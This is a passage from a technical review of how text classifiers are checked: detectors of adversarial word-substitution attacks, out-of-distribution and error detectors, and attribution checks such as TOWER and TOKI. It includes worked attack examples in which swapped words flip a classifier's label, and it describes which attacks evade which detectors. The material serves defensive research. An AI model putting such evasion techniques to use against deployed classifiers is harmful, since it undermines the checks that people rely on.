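The paper's headline figure is a detection accuracy above 85%, on test sets where guessing would give 50%. The average was 88.5%, and 13 of the 18 combinations were above 85%. The other five all involved BERT-Attack, and the lowest accuracy was 75.5%, for one of the classifiers on film reviews. Attacks that choose words to fit the context are therefore harder for GPS to detect too, though it doesn't use word frequency.

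GPS requires access to the classifier's internals and attacked texts for training. It can be less accurate when the attacker uses a method that the network was not trained on. A network trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score of 0.943 on that attack but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. A network trained on BERT-Attack scored 0.844 on that attack and 0.862 on DeepWordBug. Changing the kind of text made little difference in one test, where a network trained on restaurant reviews scored 0.883 on those and 0.878 on film reviews. GPS relies on attacked texts being unstable in similar ways across attacks, which held for most of the pairs that Tuck and Verma tested.

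### RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, a detector from Zhu and colleagues, needs only output probabilities from the classifier and no attacked texts for training. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words. In that training, one network fills hidden positions, typically 15% of a text, with plausible guesses, and a second network learns to tell the guesses from the original words. RTD-Guard uses the second network unchanged, because an attacker's substitutions resemble the guesses it learned to recognise.

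For a text *x* that the classifier has assigned to class *c*, RTD-Guard works as follows:

1. ELECTRA gives each word or word piece a probability of being a replacement.
2. The five pieces with the highest probabilities are masked, which produces a second text *x*ᵐ.
3. The classifier processes both texts, and the detection score is *S* = (*f*(*x*)𝑐 − *f*(*x*ᵐ)𝑐)², the squared change in the probability of class *c*.
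4. RTD-Guard raises the alarm if *S* is greater than a threshold, by default 0.09. This corresponds to a change of more than 0.3 in the probability.

The classifier assigned one test text, a news item about the Schröder family adopting a Russian orphan, to "World" with a probability of 0.99. An attack changed "adopts" to "enact" and the child's name from "Victoria" to "Clockwork", and the label became "Sci/Tech" with a probability of 0.72. Three of RTD-Guard's five masks covered parts of the new words, and the other two covered punctuation from a formatting code. With the masks in place, the probability of "World" returned to 0.99, so that of "Sci/Tech" must have fallen by about 0.7. This gives a score of about 0.5, well above the threshold.

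The masks don't have to cover every substitution. In an item about Olympic cycling, an attack changed 11 words and moved the label from "Sports" to "Sci/Tech". All five masks fell on altered words, and "Sports" returned to 0.98 even though the other six altered words stayed in place.

RTD-Guard depends on three assumptions about attacked and untouched texts:

- The substituted words look out of place in their context.
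- The attack depends on several substitutions working together and only just changes the label, so hiding a few of them reverses it.
- Hiding the oddest-looking words in an untouched text barely affects the classifier, because these are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words.

The last assumption might fail for a classifier that relies on such a name, which could cause false alarms on correct predictions.

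Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with six other detectors on three datasets and four attacks. RTD-Guard caught the largest share of attacked texts, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The table compares it with FGWS on two of the datasets, with each detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flags 10% of untouched texts.

| Attack | FGWS, AG News | RTD-Guard, AG News | FGWS, IMDB | RTD-Guard, IMDB |
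|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% |
| TF-adj | 64.1% | 100% | 72.6% | 96.3% |

The difference is largest for BAE and TF-adj, which tend to avoid the rare words that FGWS looks for. ELECTRA can detect substituted words that are common but look wrong in their sentence, which a frequency check would miss. RTD-Guard is fast because it runs the classifier only twice per text, but it needs a version of ELECTRA, or a similar model, for the language of the text.

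These attacks all stop as soon as the label changes, which favours detectors that look for texts near that point. Yoo and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker continues until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. Their own detector, which measures how unusual a text's internal representation is, lost 2.8 to 5.2 points of AUC on film reviews. FGWS gained 0.8 to 2.5 points, probably because the longer attacks replaced more words. RTD-Guard's results come from the standard attacks, so they don't show how well it would detect these longer ones.

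### How the test sets are built

Zhu and colleagues took their test texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, which covers four datasets, four attacks and four classifiers. In the benchmark's main design, Yoo and colleagues drew two separate samples from a dataset's test data. In the first sample, they attacked each text that the classifier labelled correctly and kept only those for which the attack changed the classifier's label. They left the second sample untouched. The two groups are roughly equal in size, and the detector has to separate them.

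In their alternative design, both groups come from the same sample, so each attacked text appears alongside its original. The proportion of attacked texts then depends on how often the attack succeeds. Tuck and Verma also used balanced test sets and discarded failed attacks.

Two rates summarise a detector's results: the true positive rate, which is the share of successful attacks it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of untouched texts it flags. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, defines its detection rate in the same way as the true positive rate, counting only successful attacks.

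A balanced test set makes detectors look more useful than they would be where attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 10% of untouched texts. With 500 attacked and 500 untouched texts, it raises 500 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 texts are attacked, it raises 10 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Yoo and colleagues saw a milder effect with their own detector on TF-adj attacks. Its F1 score fell from 95.0% on balanced data to 73.7% when there were about nine untouched texts for each attacked one, although its true positive rate stayed the same.

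Leaving out failed attacks also makes detection easier. When Yoo and colleagues added them to the attacked group, detection became much worse for BAE and TF-adj, the attacks that fail most often. Some of the failed attacks were almost identical to untouched texts, so whether a detector should flag them is debatable.

Each text in these test sets is marked as either attacked or untouched, and a detector's score depends only on how well it predicts that mark. The test sets contain no information about the classifier's evidence. The untouched group includes texts that the classifier labelled wrongly, and a detector is scored as correct when it doesn't flag them.

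A detector gets the same credit for accepting an unattacked newsgroup post whether the post's correct label rests on the word "Posting" or on what the writer says about religion. If the detector flagged the post because hiding "Posting" changed the classifier's output, the benchmark would count that as an error. The attacked texts can't show whether a detector recognizes sound evidence either. The classifier labeled all of them correctly before the attack, but the benchmark doesn't record whether those predictions rested on sound evidence.

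## How unfamiliar inputs and likely errors are detected

Many wrong labels occur without an attack. A classifier may receive a kind of text that its training data did not contain, or it may misjudge an ordinary one. Out-of-distribution detectors identify unfamiliar texts, while error detectors identify predictions that are probably wrong. Both compute a score for each text and flag the text when the score crosses a threshold. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they often use the same scores.

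### Detection by uncertainty and by distance

A classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called features, and then turns the features into a probability for each class. Out-of-distribution detectors can use either the probabilities or the features.

Uncertainty-based detectors use the probabilities. The most common score is the maximum softmax probability,

*s*(*x*) = max𝑐 *p*(*y* = *c* | *x*),

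which is simply the classifier's confidence. (Softmax is the formula that converts a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities.) A low score counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. If a classifier of film reviews gave a legal contract a probability of 0.55 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative", the score would be 0.55, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the contract.

Distance-based detectors use the features. The Mahalanobis method averages the features of the training texts in each class *c* to find the centre of the class, *μ*𝑐. It also computes a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a text with features *e*(*x*), the score is

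*s*(*x*) = −min𝑐 (*e*(*x*) − *μ*𝑐)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*𝑐).

This is the negative squared distance to the nearest class centre, so a low score again suggests an unfamiliar text. Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the training texts hardly vary. Suppose film reviews have a standard deviation of 1 in one feature and 5 in another, and the two features vary independently. For a contract 5 units from the centre in both features, the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance and the second adds only 1.

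A detector's performance depends on its threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the results for every threshold. The vertical axis shows the share of target cases that the detector flags, and the horizontal axis shows the share of other cases that it flags by mistake. A good detector's curve passes close to the top-left corner, which represents flagging every target case with no false alarms. Guessing produces a diagonal line, because flagging a random 30% of texts flags about 30% of each group. A curve below the diagonal means that the score tends to rank the cases the wrong way round. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the same measure as the AUC that Yoo and colleagues used for attack detectors.

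### Why neither score measures unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that both kinds of detector measure the wrong thing. Uncertainty-based detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label is right, but a familiar kind of text, such as a film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot, can still be hard to label. A classifier can also be confident about a text unlike any in its training data, because the text happens to contain features that separate the known classes.

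They tested this on text with BART, a language model that had learned natural language inference from MultiNLI and labelled 96.3% of its test data correctly. They set the threshold so that 95% of MultiNLI pairs passed as familiar, and then tried two other datasets with four uncertainty scores. Depending on the score, between 95.0% and 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, also passed as familiar. A detector that passed a random 95% of texts would do as well. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, between 82.6% and 88.4% passed. (The paper's main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which doesn't match its detailed results.)

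The model's confidence on SNLI is weaker evidence of a failure than its confidence on QNLI. SNLI has the same task and three labels as MultiNLI, so the model may have been confident because it labelled the captions correctly. QNLI's task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and MultiNLI's labels do not fit that task well.

Distance-based detectors have a different problem because a classifier only has to learn features that separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The same could happen with text. A classifier can separate positive from negative film reviews without learning how films differ from restaurants,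 so an enthusiastic restaurant review might land near the centre of its positive class.

Even when the features capture a difference, the distance also includes many directions irrelevant to it. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets, and developers rarely know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

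One proposed way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Another remedy is to model the training data directly and flag any input with a low probability *p*(*x*). By Bayes' rule, however, the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x*), which *p*(*x*) alone does not determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1, in which familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar values on 2. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Moving the model's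 centre far to the left would make it fit the familiar data very badly but detect unfamiliar values better.

These experiments show that the scores can fail badly, but not that they are always useless. With the largest image model Li and colleagues tested, 33% to 48% of unfamiliar texture images passed as familiar, whereas guessing would be expected to pass 95%. They accept that training on large and varied data generally improves detection, but they don't think it removes the underlying problem.

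### Recent results on text

Many detectors for language models average the features of all the words in a text before computing a score, which can hide a few unusual words. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) uses the features of individual words instead. For a model summarising news articles, it reduced the false positive rate from 27.84% to 4.67% at a true positive rate of 95%. For a model translating English into French, the rate fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. Both models generate text rather than assign labels, so the figures may not carry over to classifiers, but they show how much the difficulty depends on the task and the data.

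*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) shows how confident a text classifier can be outside its training data. The classifier estimates the probability that a machine wrote a text. On 10,000 texts from ten subject areas that were absent from its training data, 99.4% of its probabilities were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. People had written 5,000 of the texts, and the classifier gave 3,019 of these (60.4%) a probability near 1. A detector that looked for low confidence would have passed almost all of the 10,000 texts as familiar.

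*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) frames this same task as out-of-distribution detection. It treats machine-written text as familiar and human writing as the outliers, because human writing is too varied to form a single class. Which texts count as unfamiliar therefore depends partly on the developer's choice.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

Developers often use out-of-distribution detectors to prevent wrong labels, but unfamiliarity and error don't always coincide, as Guérin and colleagues point out.

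| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No reason for an alarm | A perfect out-of-distribution detector misses the error |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A perfect out-of-distribution detector raises a needless alarm | A perfect out-of-distribution detector catches the error |

The newsgroup classifier from Ribeiro and colleagues shows both mismatches between unfamiliar inputs and classification errors. If web pages count as unfamiliar, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject all 1,638 of them, although the classifier labelled about 940 correctly. The detector would also accept every newsgroup post in the test data, including the 6% that the classifier labelled wrongly.

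Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch between unfamiliar images and classifier errors. They knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two classifiers. When the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the classifier didn't have, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were distorted or attacked versions of familiar ones.

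Needless alarms occurred only with the distorted and attacked images, since a classifier can't correctly label an image whose class isn't among its labels. In one example, brightening the images reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one.

The share of missed errors also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 texts are familiar and the classifier labels 95% of those correctly, while the other 100 belong to new classes. The classifier makes 45 errors on the familiar texts and 100 on the others. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss the 45 errors on familiar texts, or 31% of all errors.

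A correct "Atheism" label that rests on the word "Posting" belongs in the top-left cell of the table, so even perfect out-of-distribution and error detectors would miss it. An error detector might catch some of the wrong labels that this reliance causes on web pages, but it would not be expected to flag the earlier labels, because they were correct.

### Error detection by confidence

The usual way to handle a likely error is to let the classifier abstain, which is called selective classification. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines it with a threshold *τ* and a score *g* that is higher for more doubtful predictions. The system returns the label *f*(*x*) if *g*(*x*, *f*) ≤ *τ* and gives no answer otherwise. Traditionally, *g* is based on the classifier's confidence, so the system abstains when confidence is low.

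Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, work out what an ideal error detector would use. They show that it needs only one quantity for each input, the true probability that the label is wrong:

Pe(*x*) = 1 − *P*(*Y* = *f*(*x*) | *x*).

Nobody knows this probability in practice, so a detector has to estimate it from the classifier's output. The simplest estimate is one minus the confidence. DOCTOR also offers an estimate that uses all the class probabilities, 1 − Σ *p*(*y* | *x*)².

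When BERT classifiers labelled three sets of reviews, their confidence alone separated correct from wrong labels with an AUROC of 83.7% for films (IMDB), 87.4% for fashion products and 67.3% for software. Even on the film reviews, catching 95% of the errors meant also rejecting 61.7% of the correct labels.

With the squared probabilities, the AUROC for film reviews was 84.4% and the share of correct labels rejected was 54.2%. This is unlikely to be a real improvement, because the film reviews have only two possible labels, in which case both scores rank the predictions in the same order. The difference may come from the thresholds Granese and colleagues used to draw the curves.

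*Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluates Jev, a model that judges whether texts contain AI failures such as deception. Jev's confidence separated its right decisions from its wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.745 and 0.780, depending on how it gave its answer. For social bias, however, the AUROC was 0.355, and the most confident 10% of its decisions were all wrong. The general question put to Jev did not describe social bias, so its confidence applied to a different question from the one that determined the correct answer.

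Granese and colleagues aim to decide whether a prediction "should be trusted", by which they mean only that the label is correct. Their formula for Pe(*x*) does not include the evidence behind the label. An ideal error detector should therefore accept an "Atheism" label that rests only on the word "Posting", because that word reliably predicts the label in the newsgroup archive.

### The trust score

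A classifier's confidence can be misleading about its own errors, so Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare its label with the labels of similar training examples. Their trust score works as follows:

1. For each class, discard a fraction *α* of the training examples, choosing those that lie furthest from their neighbours. These may be outliers or have the wrong label.
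2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first:

*ξ* = *d*(*x*, nearest other class) / *d*(*x*, predicted class).

Suppose a post lies at a distance of 2 from the nearest "Atheism" example and 6 from the nearest "Christianity" example. The trust score is 3 if the classifier predicts "Atheism" and 1/3 if it predicts "Christianity". The lower score is a sign that the prediction may be wrong. A score above 1 means that the classifier predicts the same label as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest example.

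Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score identified correct labels better than the classifier's confidence when the data had few or a moderate number of dimensions. The score worked less well on data with many dimensions, which matters for text because language models typically represent it with hundreds of numbers. It generally worked better when distances were measured between the classifier's own internal features than between less processed ones.

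Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable label. The label can still be wrong, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier often mislabels very ambiguous inputs.

Agreement with the labels of nearby posts doesn't guarantee sound evidence either. Headers help to predict the label within the newsgroup archive, so the most accurate possible classifier would use them too. An "Atheism" post with "Posting" in its header may also lie close to other "Atheism" posts because they share that header, especially if the distances come from the features of a classifier that relies on the word. The post's label would then match its neighbours' labels for the same bad reason.

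### Confidence and trustworthy predictions

Tung and colleagues tested whether confidence can separate trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions. They used labelled predictions from five collections covering topics such as film reviews, hate speech, mental health and software bugs.

The share of untrustworthy predictions among those with a confidence of 0.8 or more ranged from 2% to 29%. Much of this spread comes from differences between the collections, since the overall share of untrustworthy predictions ranged from 2% for software issues to 38% for mental-health posts. Predictions with a confidence above 0.9 tended to be trustworthy more often, with shares between 76% and 99%. The range for predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 was 49% to 91%, about the same as the 51% to 92% for those below 0.8.

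The ROC curves show performance across all confidence thresholds, not just one cutoff. Trustworthy predictions are the positive class, so a false positive is an untrustworthy prediction with confidence high enough to pass the threshold. Most of the curves lay near the diagonal, so no threshold separated the two groups well. The curve for software issues was slightly better, though that collection contained only 45 untrustworthy predictions among 2,232.

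For the collection that Tung and colleagues themselves labelled, the curve fell below the diagonal, which would mean untrustworthy predictions tended to have higher confidence than trustworthy ones. That collection had only 19 untrustworthy predictions, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. Mistakes in the human-derived labels would also push all the curves towards the diagonal and make confidence look less informative than it is.

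## How an automatic check judges the words behind a prediction

Confidence hardly separates trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions, so a reviewer has to look at the words behind each one. People can do this with little training. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers the newsgroup classifier's attributions and asked them to mark the words it should stop using. Each worker saw ten posts with ten words per post and judged the words by their meaning alone, without knowing about the web pages later used as a test. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the marked words and showed the new attributions to other workers. After three rounds, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the about 200 words removed on average, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers.

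This result suggests that the words that fail elsewhere are often unrelated in meaning to the class. The newsgroup posts are an easy case, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. Reading attributions is also slow. A round of ten posts took 3.6 minutes on average, so one person would need about 60 hours for 10,000 predictions.

In software testing, an oracle is anything that decides whether a program's output is right. Cho and colleagues built TOWER, a trustworthiness oracle that automatically judges the words behind a prediction, and Tung and colleagues followed it with TOKI. Such an oracle needs a rule for telling sound words from unsound ones. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't need a rule in their simulation because they marked the untrustworthy words in advance. Nobody has a list of untrustworthy words for a real classifier, so TOWER and TOKI use relatedness in meaning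 instead.

### How LIME computes the scores

TOWER takes its words from LIME, which deletes random words from a text and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. Let *f*(*z*) be the probability that the classifier gives to the predicted class for a copy *z* of the text *x*. LIME approximates it with a sum *g*(*z*), which consists of a constant and the scores of the words that remain in the copy. It chooses the scores to minimise

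Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where the sum runs over all the copies and the weight π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²).

For text, *D* is the cosine distance between the word counts of the original and the copy. It is zero if no words are missing and grows as more are removed. The width *σ* controls how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. For a text of ten different words and a *σ* of 0.25, a copy with one word missing has a distance of about 0.05 and a weight of 0.96. With five words missing, the distance is about 0.29 and the weight is 0.25.

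LIME selects a handful of the most useful words with a method that pushes small scores to zero, then fits the scores of those words. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies.

The sum *g* gives each word the same contribution regardless of which other words are present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier's output depends strongly on combinations of words, even among texts very close to the original, there may be no such sum that describes the classifier well.

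### TOWER compares each word with the class name

TOWER compares each of the words with the highest LIME scores to the name of the predicted class. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "church" should end up closer to "Christianity" than "host" does.

The usual measure of closeness between two words with embeddings **u** and **v** is their cosine similarity,

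cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A cosine of 0.4 doesn't mean much by itself, because typical values vary from one set of embeddings to another. Cho and colleagues therefore used 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs of words to set a threshold that separates the two groups. A word counts as related to the class if its similarity to the class name is above the threshold.

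From these comparisons, TOWER returns one of three verdicts: trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined. A person would still have to review the undefined cases.

A threshold chosen to separate synonyms from random word pairs has two problems. It may be too strict for words that are related but not synonymous, such as "penguin" and "Antarctica". It may also fail to separate opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive", because random pairs rarely consist of opposites.

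A class name is also only one or a few words, and sound evidence can be related to it indirectly. "Extension" may not be close to "computer" in a set of embeddings, but it is close to "file", which is close to "computer". TOWER's direct comparison can miss such a link.

### TOKI builds a list of keywords first

TOKI adds the intermediate words. Before it judges any new prediction, it collects the words that the classifier has used for each class and finds out which of them are related to the class name. For a class *c*, it works as follows:

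1. Run the classifier on the training texts, keep the correct predictions of class *c*, and compute word attributions for them.
2. Pool the words that contributed to these predictions. Call the pool *P*𝑐.
3. Group the words in the pool into clusters with similar embeddings.
4. Keep the clusters that are close to the class name. Their words are the keywords, *K*𝑐.

These steps produce a reference list that TOKI can reuse for every prediction of the class. To judge a new prediction, it takes the words that contributed to it and continues:

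5. For each word *w*, find the nearest word in the pool,

 *n*(*w*) = argmax cos(**w**, **v**), over all words *v* in *P*𝑐.

6. Count *w* as related to the class if *n*(*w*) is a keyword, and as unrelated otherwise.
7. Add up the attribution scores *e*(*w*) in each group. The prediction passes as trustworthy if

 Σ *e*(*w*) over related words ≥ Σ *e*(*w*) over unrelated words.

If "file" is a keyword for the class "computer" and is the nearest pool word to "extension", TOKI counts "extension" as related.

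The pool also needs the words outside the keyword clusters. Without them, every new word's nearest neighbour would be a keyword, and every prediction would pass. In the newsgroup data, the pool for "Atheism" would contain "Posting" and "Host" because the classifier used them in many correct predictions. If their cluster is far from the word "atheism", they stay in the pool as non-keywords. "Posting" in a new explanation then matches the same word in the pool and counts as unrelated.

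Different embedding methods can disagree about which words are close, so TOKI takes a vote among six of them. The vote can correct an error that only one or two methods make, but it does little to prevent errors that all six share. Shared errors are a real possibility when the methods all learn from the contexts in which words occur.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a film review "negative". The scores and the nearest pool words in this example are invented.

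| Word | Attribution score | Nearest word in the pool | Is it a keyword? | Verdict on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.20 | tedious | Yes | Related |
| boring | 0.10 | boring | Yes | Related |
| back | 0.25 | went | No | Unrelated |
| the | 0.15 | this | No | Unrelated |
| through | 0.05 | across | No | Unrelated |

The related words score 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 in total, and the unrelated ones score 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45. TOKI therefore rates the prediction as untrustworthy, although "slow" and "boring" are good reasons for the label.

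Small choices can change the verdict. If a developer removed very common words such as "the" before the comparison, the totals would be 0.30 and 0.30, and the prediction would pass. The verdict also doesn't reflect the size of the difference. A prediction with totals of 0.30 and 0.45 gets the same verdict as one that rests entirely on "Posting", though a reviewer would probably want to see the "Posting" one first.

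The same prediction could pass the test from Ribeiro and colleagues, which only requires the label to stay the same without the untrustworthy words. If the classifier gave "negative" a probability of 0.98, subtracting the 0.45 for "back", "the" and "through" would leave 0.53, so the label would still be "negative".

### Vague class names and opposite meanings

The method depends heavily on the class name. "Computer" and "atheism" name topics, and texts about a topic tend to contain words related to its name. But "positive" names an attitude, and the word also occurs with "test", "charge" and "number". The evidence in a positive film review might be "moving", "hilarious" or "masterpiece", which have little to do with the usual contexts of "positive".

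Opposites cause a more specific problem because they often occur in nearly identical contexts. For example, a hotel can be expensive or inexpensive in otherwise identical sentences. Embeddings learned from contexts therefore place opposites close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. They include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) describes the same confusion for "formal", whose related words include both "conventional" and "informal".

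"Positive" and "negative" are likely to behave the same way, so a direct comparison with the class name could count "dreadful" as related to the positive class. TOKI's keywords reduce this risk, because a classifier will seldom have used "dreadful" to correctly predict "positive". But the risk returns when TOKI judges a new word. If "dreadful" appears in an explanation of a positive label, its nearest word in the pool might be "wonderful", and TOKI would count it as related.

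Mrkšić and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting finished embeddings using lists of known synonyms and opposites. With *d* = 1 − cos(**u**, **v**) as the distance between two words, their method adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − *d*) for each pair of opposites, which is zero only when the angle between the two embeddings is at least 90°. Another penalty pulls synonyms together, and a third keeps other words close to their original neighbours. After the adjustment, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" no longer appeared among the nearest neighbours of "expensive".

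Adjusting the embeddings raised the correlation between GloVe's similarities and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. Using only a list of opposites from the dictionary WordNet raised it to 0.52, so much of the original error came from opposites.

However, the correction may not suit TOKI, which judges words by relatedness. Mrkšić and colleagues caution that embeddings adjusted for similarity will not necessarily be better for relatedness, because opposites are related but not similar. By TOKI's standard, "negative" is related to "positive". A check for sentiment would need to treat opposites as unrelated while still accepting indirect associations, which is not possible using relatedness alone.

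One part of the method by Mrkšić and colleagues might help with this. They built a system that helps people find restaurants, and treated all values of a category, such as "Chinese" and "Indian", as opposites. A developer could treat a text classifier's class names the same way, which would push "positive" and "negative" apart even if a dictionary did not list them as opposites. Words such as "dreadful" might still end up in the wrong place.

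### Negation

A phrase such as "not good" is a problem both for the scores and for the comparison of meanings. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "negative" to four versions of a short text (the numbers are invented):

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.90 |
| "good" only | 0.10 |
| "not" only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

This classifier sensibly treats "good" alone as strong evidence of a positive review and "not good" as strong evidence of a negative one. LIME must summarise this behaviour with one score per word. If the four versions count equally, the best-fitting scores are 0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". The sum then gives the full phrase a probability of 0.725 instead of the classifier's 0.90, and the explanation attributes the label almost entirely to "not".

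A check that compares "not" with the class name may well find them unrelated, since "not" occurs in texts of every kind. It would then reject a correct prediction that rests on the right phrase, "not good". If the explanation gave "good" a high score instead, the check would compare a word that normally expresses approval with "negative", and whether it found them related or unrelated, the result would not reflect what the phrase means.

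Comparing whole phrases with the class name may not solve the problem, because embeddings of longer texts also handle negation badly. According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), the embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity despite their contradictory meanings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested various general-purpose text embeddings on a simple example in which one pair of sentences should have been much more similar than the other, and most of the embeddings failed to show this. Both papers propose ways of training embeddings to represent negation better, so the problem may be smaller with specially trained models.

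### Sound evidence with an unrelated meaning

A word can be good evidence for a class even when its meaning is unrelated to the class's name. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, studied 800 genuine and 800 deceptive reviews of Chicago hotels. Their simple classifier, which relies on single words, reached an F1 score of 0.88. The words that most consistently indicated deception included "Chicago", "luxury", "husband", "vacation" and "towels".

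None of these words is obviously related to "deceptive", so a relatedness check would probably reject most of the correct predictions based on them. Qu and colleagues suggest that the words nevertheless reflect real habits of people who write fake reviews. These writers tend to repeat a hotel's full name, including the city, mention family members to make an invented story sound plausible, and list amenities without specific details. Genuine reviewers more often mention the street, the size of the room or the price.

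The researchers obtained these explanations by giving the words to language models and asking what patterns might explain them. A language model can invent a convincing reason for almost anything, so the researchers tested whether the explanations helped with the task. Four models classified the reviews with and without a list of the suggested patterns, and the list improved every model's accuracy by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that at least some of the patterns are real, but it doesn't show whether the one about hotel names is, because each model received the whole list at once.

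The word "Chicago" is poor evidence outside the Chicago reviews, even if the pattern behind it is sound, because someone inventing a review of a Houston hotel would write "Houston" instead. Qu and colleagues tested this with 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier trained on the Chicago reviews did better on the other cities when it used scores for the general patterns than when it used single words alone.

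Whether "Chicago" is sound evidence therefore depends on how broadly one describes it. The word itself is a shortcut that fails in other cities, but the broader habit of repeating the hotel's name may carry over. Crowd workers wrote the deceptive reviews in both collections, however, and people paid to invent a stay at a named hotel may repeat its name more often than professional fake reviewers do. Success in other cities therefore cannot rule out that the habit is a product of how the researchers collected the data.

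A word can seem to support the wrong class. Qu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that "problems" predicts positive sentiment, because satisfied customers write "no problems". Highlighting the words around it shows why. It is harder to see this way why "Chicago" is predictive, because the reason lies in how the whole review presents the hotel.

### Shortcuts that the check can miss

The opposite error occurs when a shortcut is related in meaning to the class. The newsgroup classifier relied on the names of frequent posters after the headers were removed. Suppose one of those posters was named Christian and wrote mostly in the "Christianity" group. The classifier could learn to recognise the man instead of the subject, but TOKI would rate "Christian" as very close in meaning to the class name and accept the predictions. The same error can occur with toxic comments, where words for groups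 of people are related in meaning to abuse without being evidence of it.

Whether a word is sound evidence for a class depends on how the text uses it, as well as on how closely it is related to the class name. A check that looks up each word on its own rates "extension" the same in a post about file names as in a post about a deadline. If the classifier predicts "computer" for both posts because of that word, only the first prediction rests on good evidence.

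LIME can only score the parts of an input that it removes, so it cannot show shortcuts that depend on the input as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". The classifier relies on the colour of the whole image, which no list of image regions can express. The equivalent in text would be word order, length or the overlap between two sentences.

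The inference models that failed on HANS seemed to rely on such overlap. When such a model correctly labels a pair about a doctor and an actor, the explanation might list "doctor", "actor" and "paid". A reader who followed the grammar would need those words too, so the list can't show whether the model followed it. Relatedness doesn't help either, because "doctor" is unrelated to "entailment" whether or not the reasoning was sound. The standard works much better for classes that name a topic than for classes that describe a relation between sentences.

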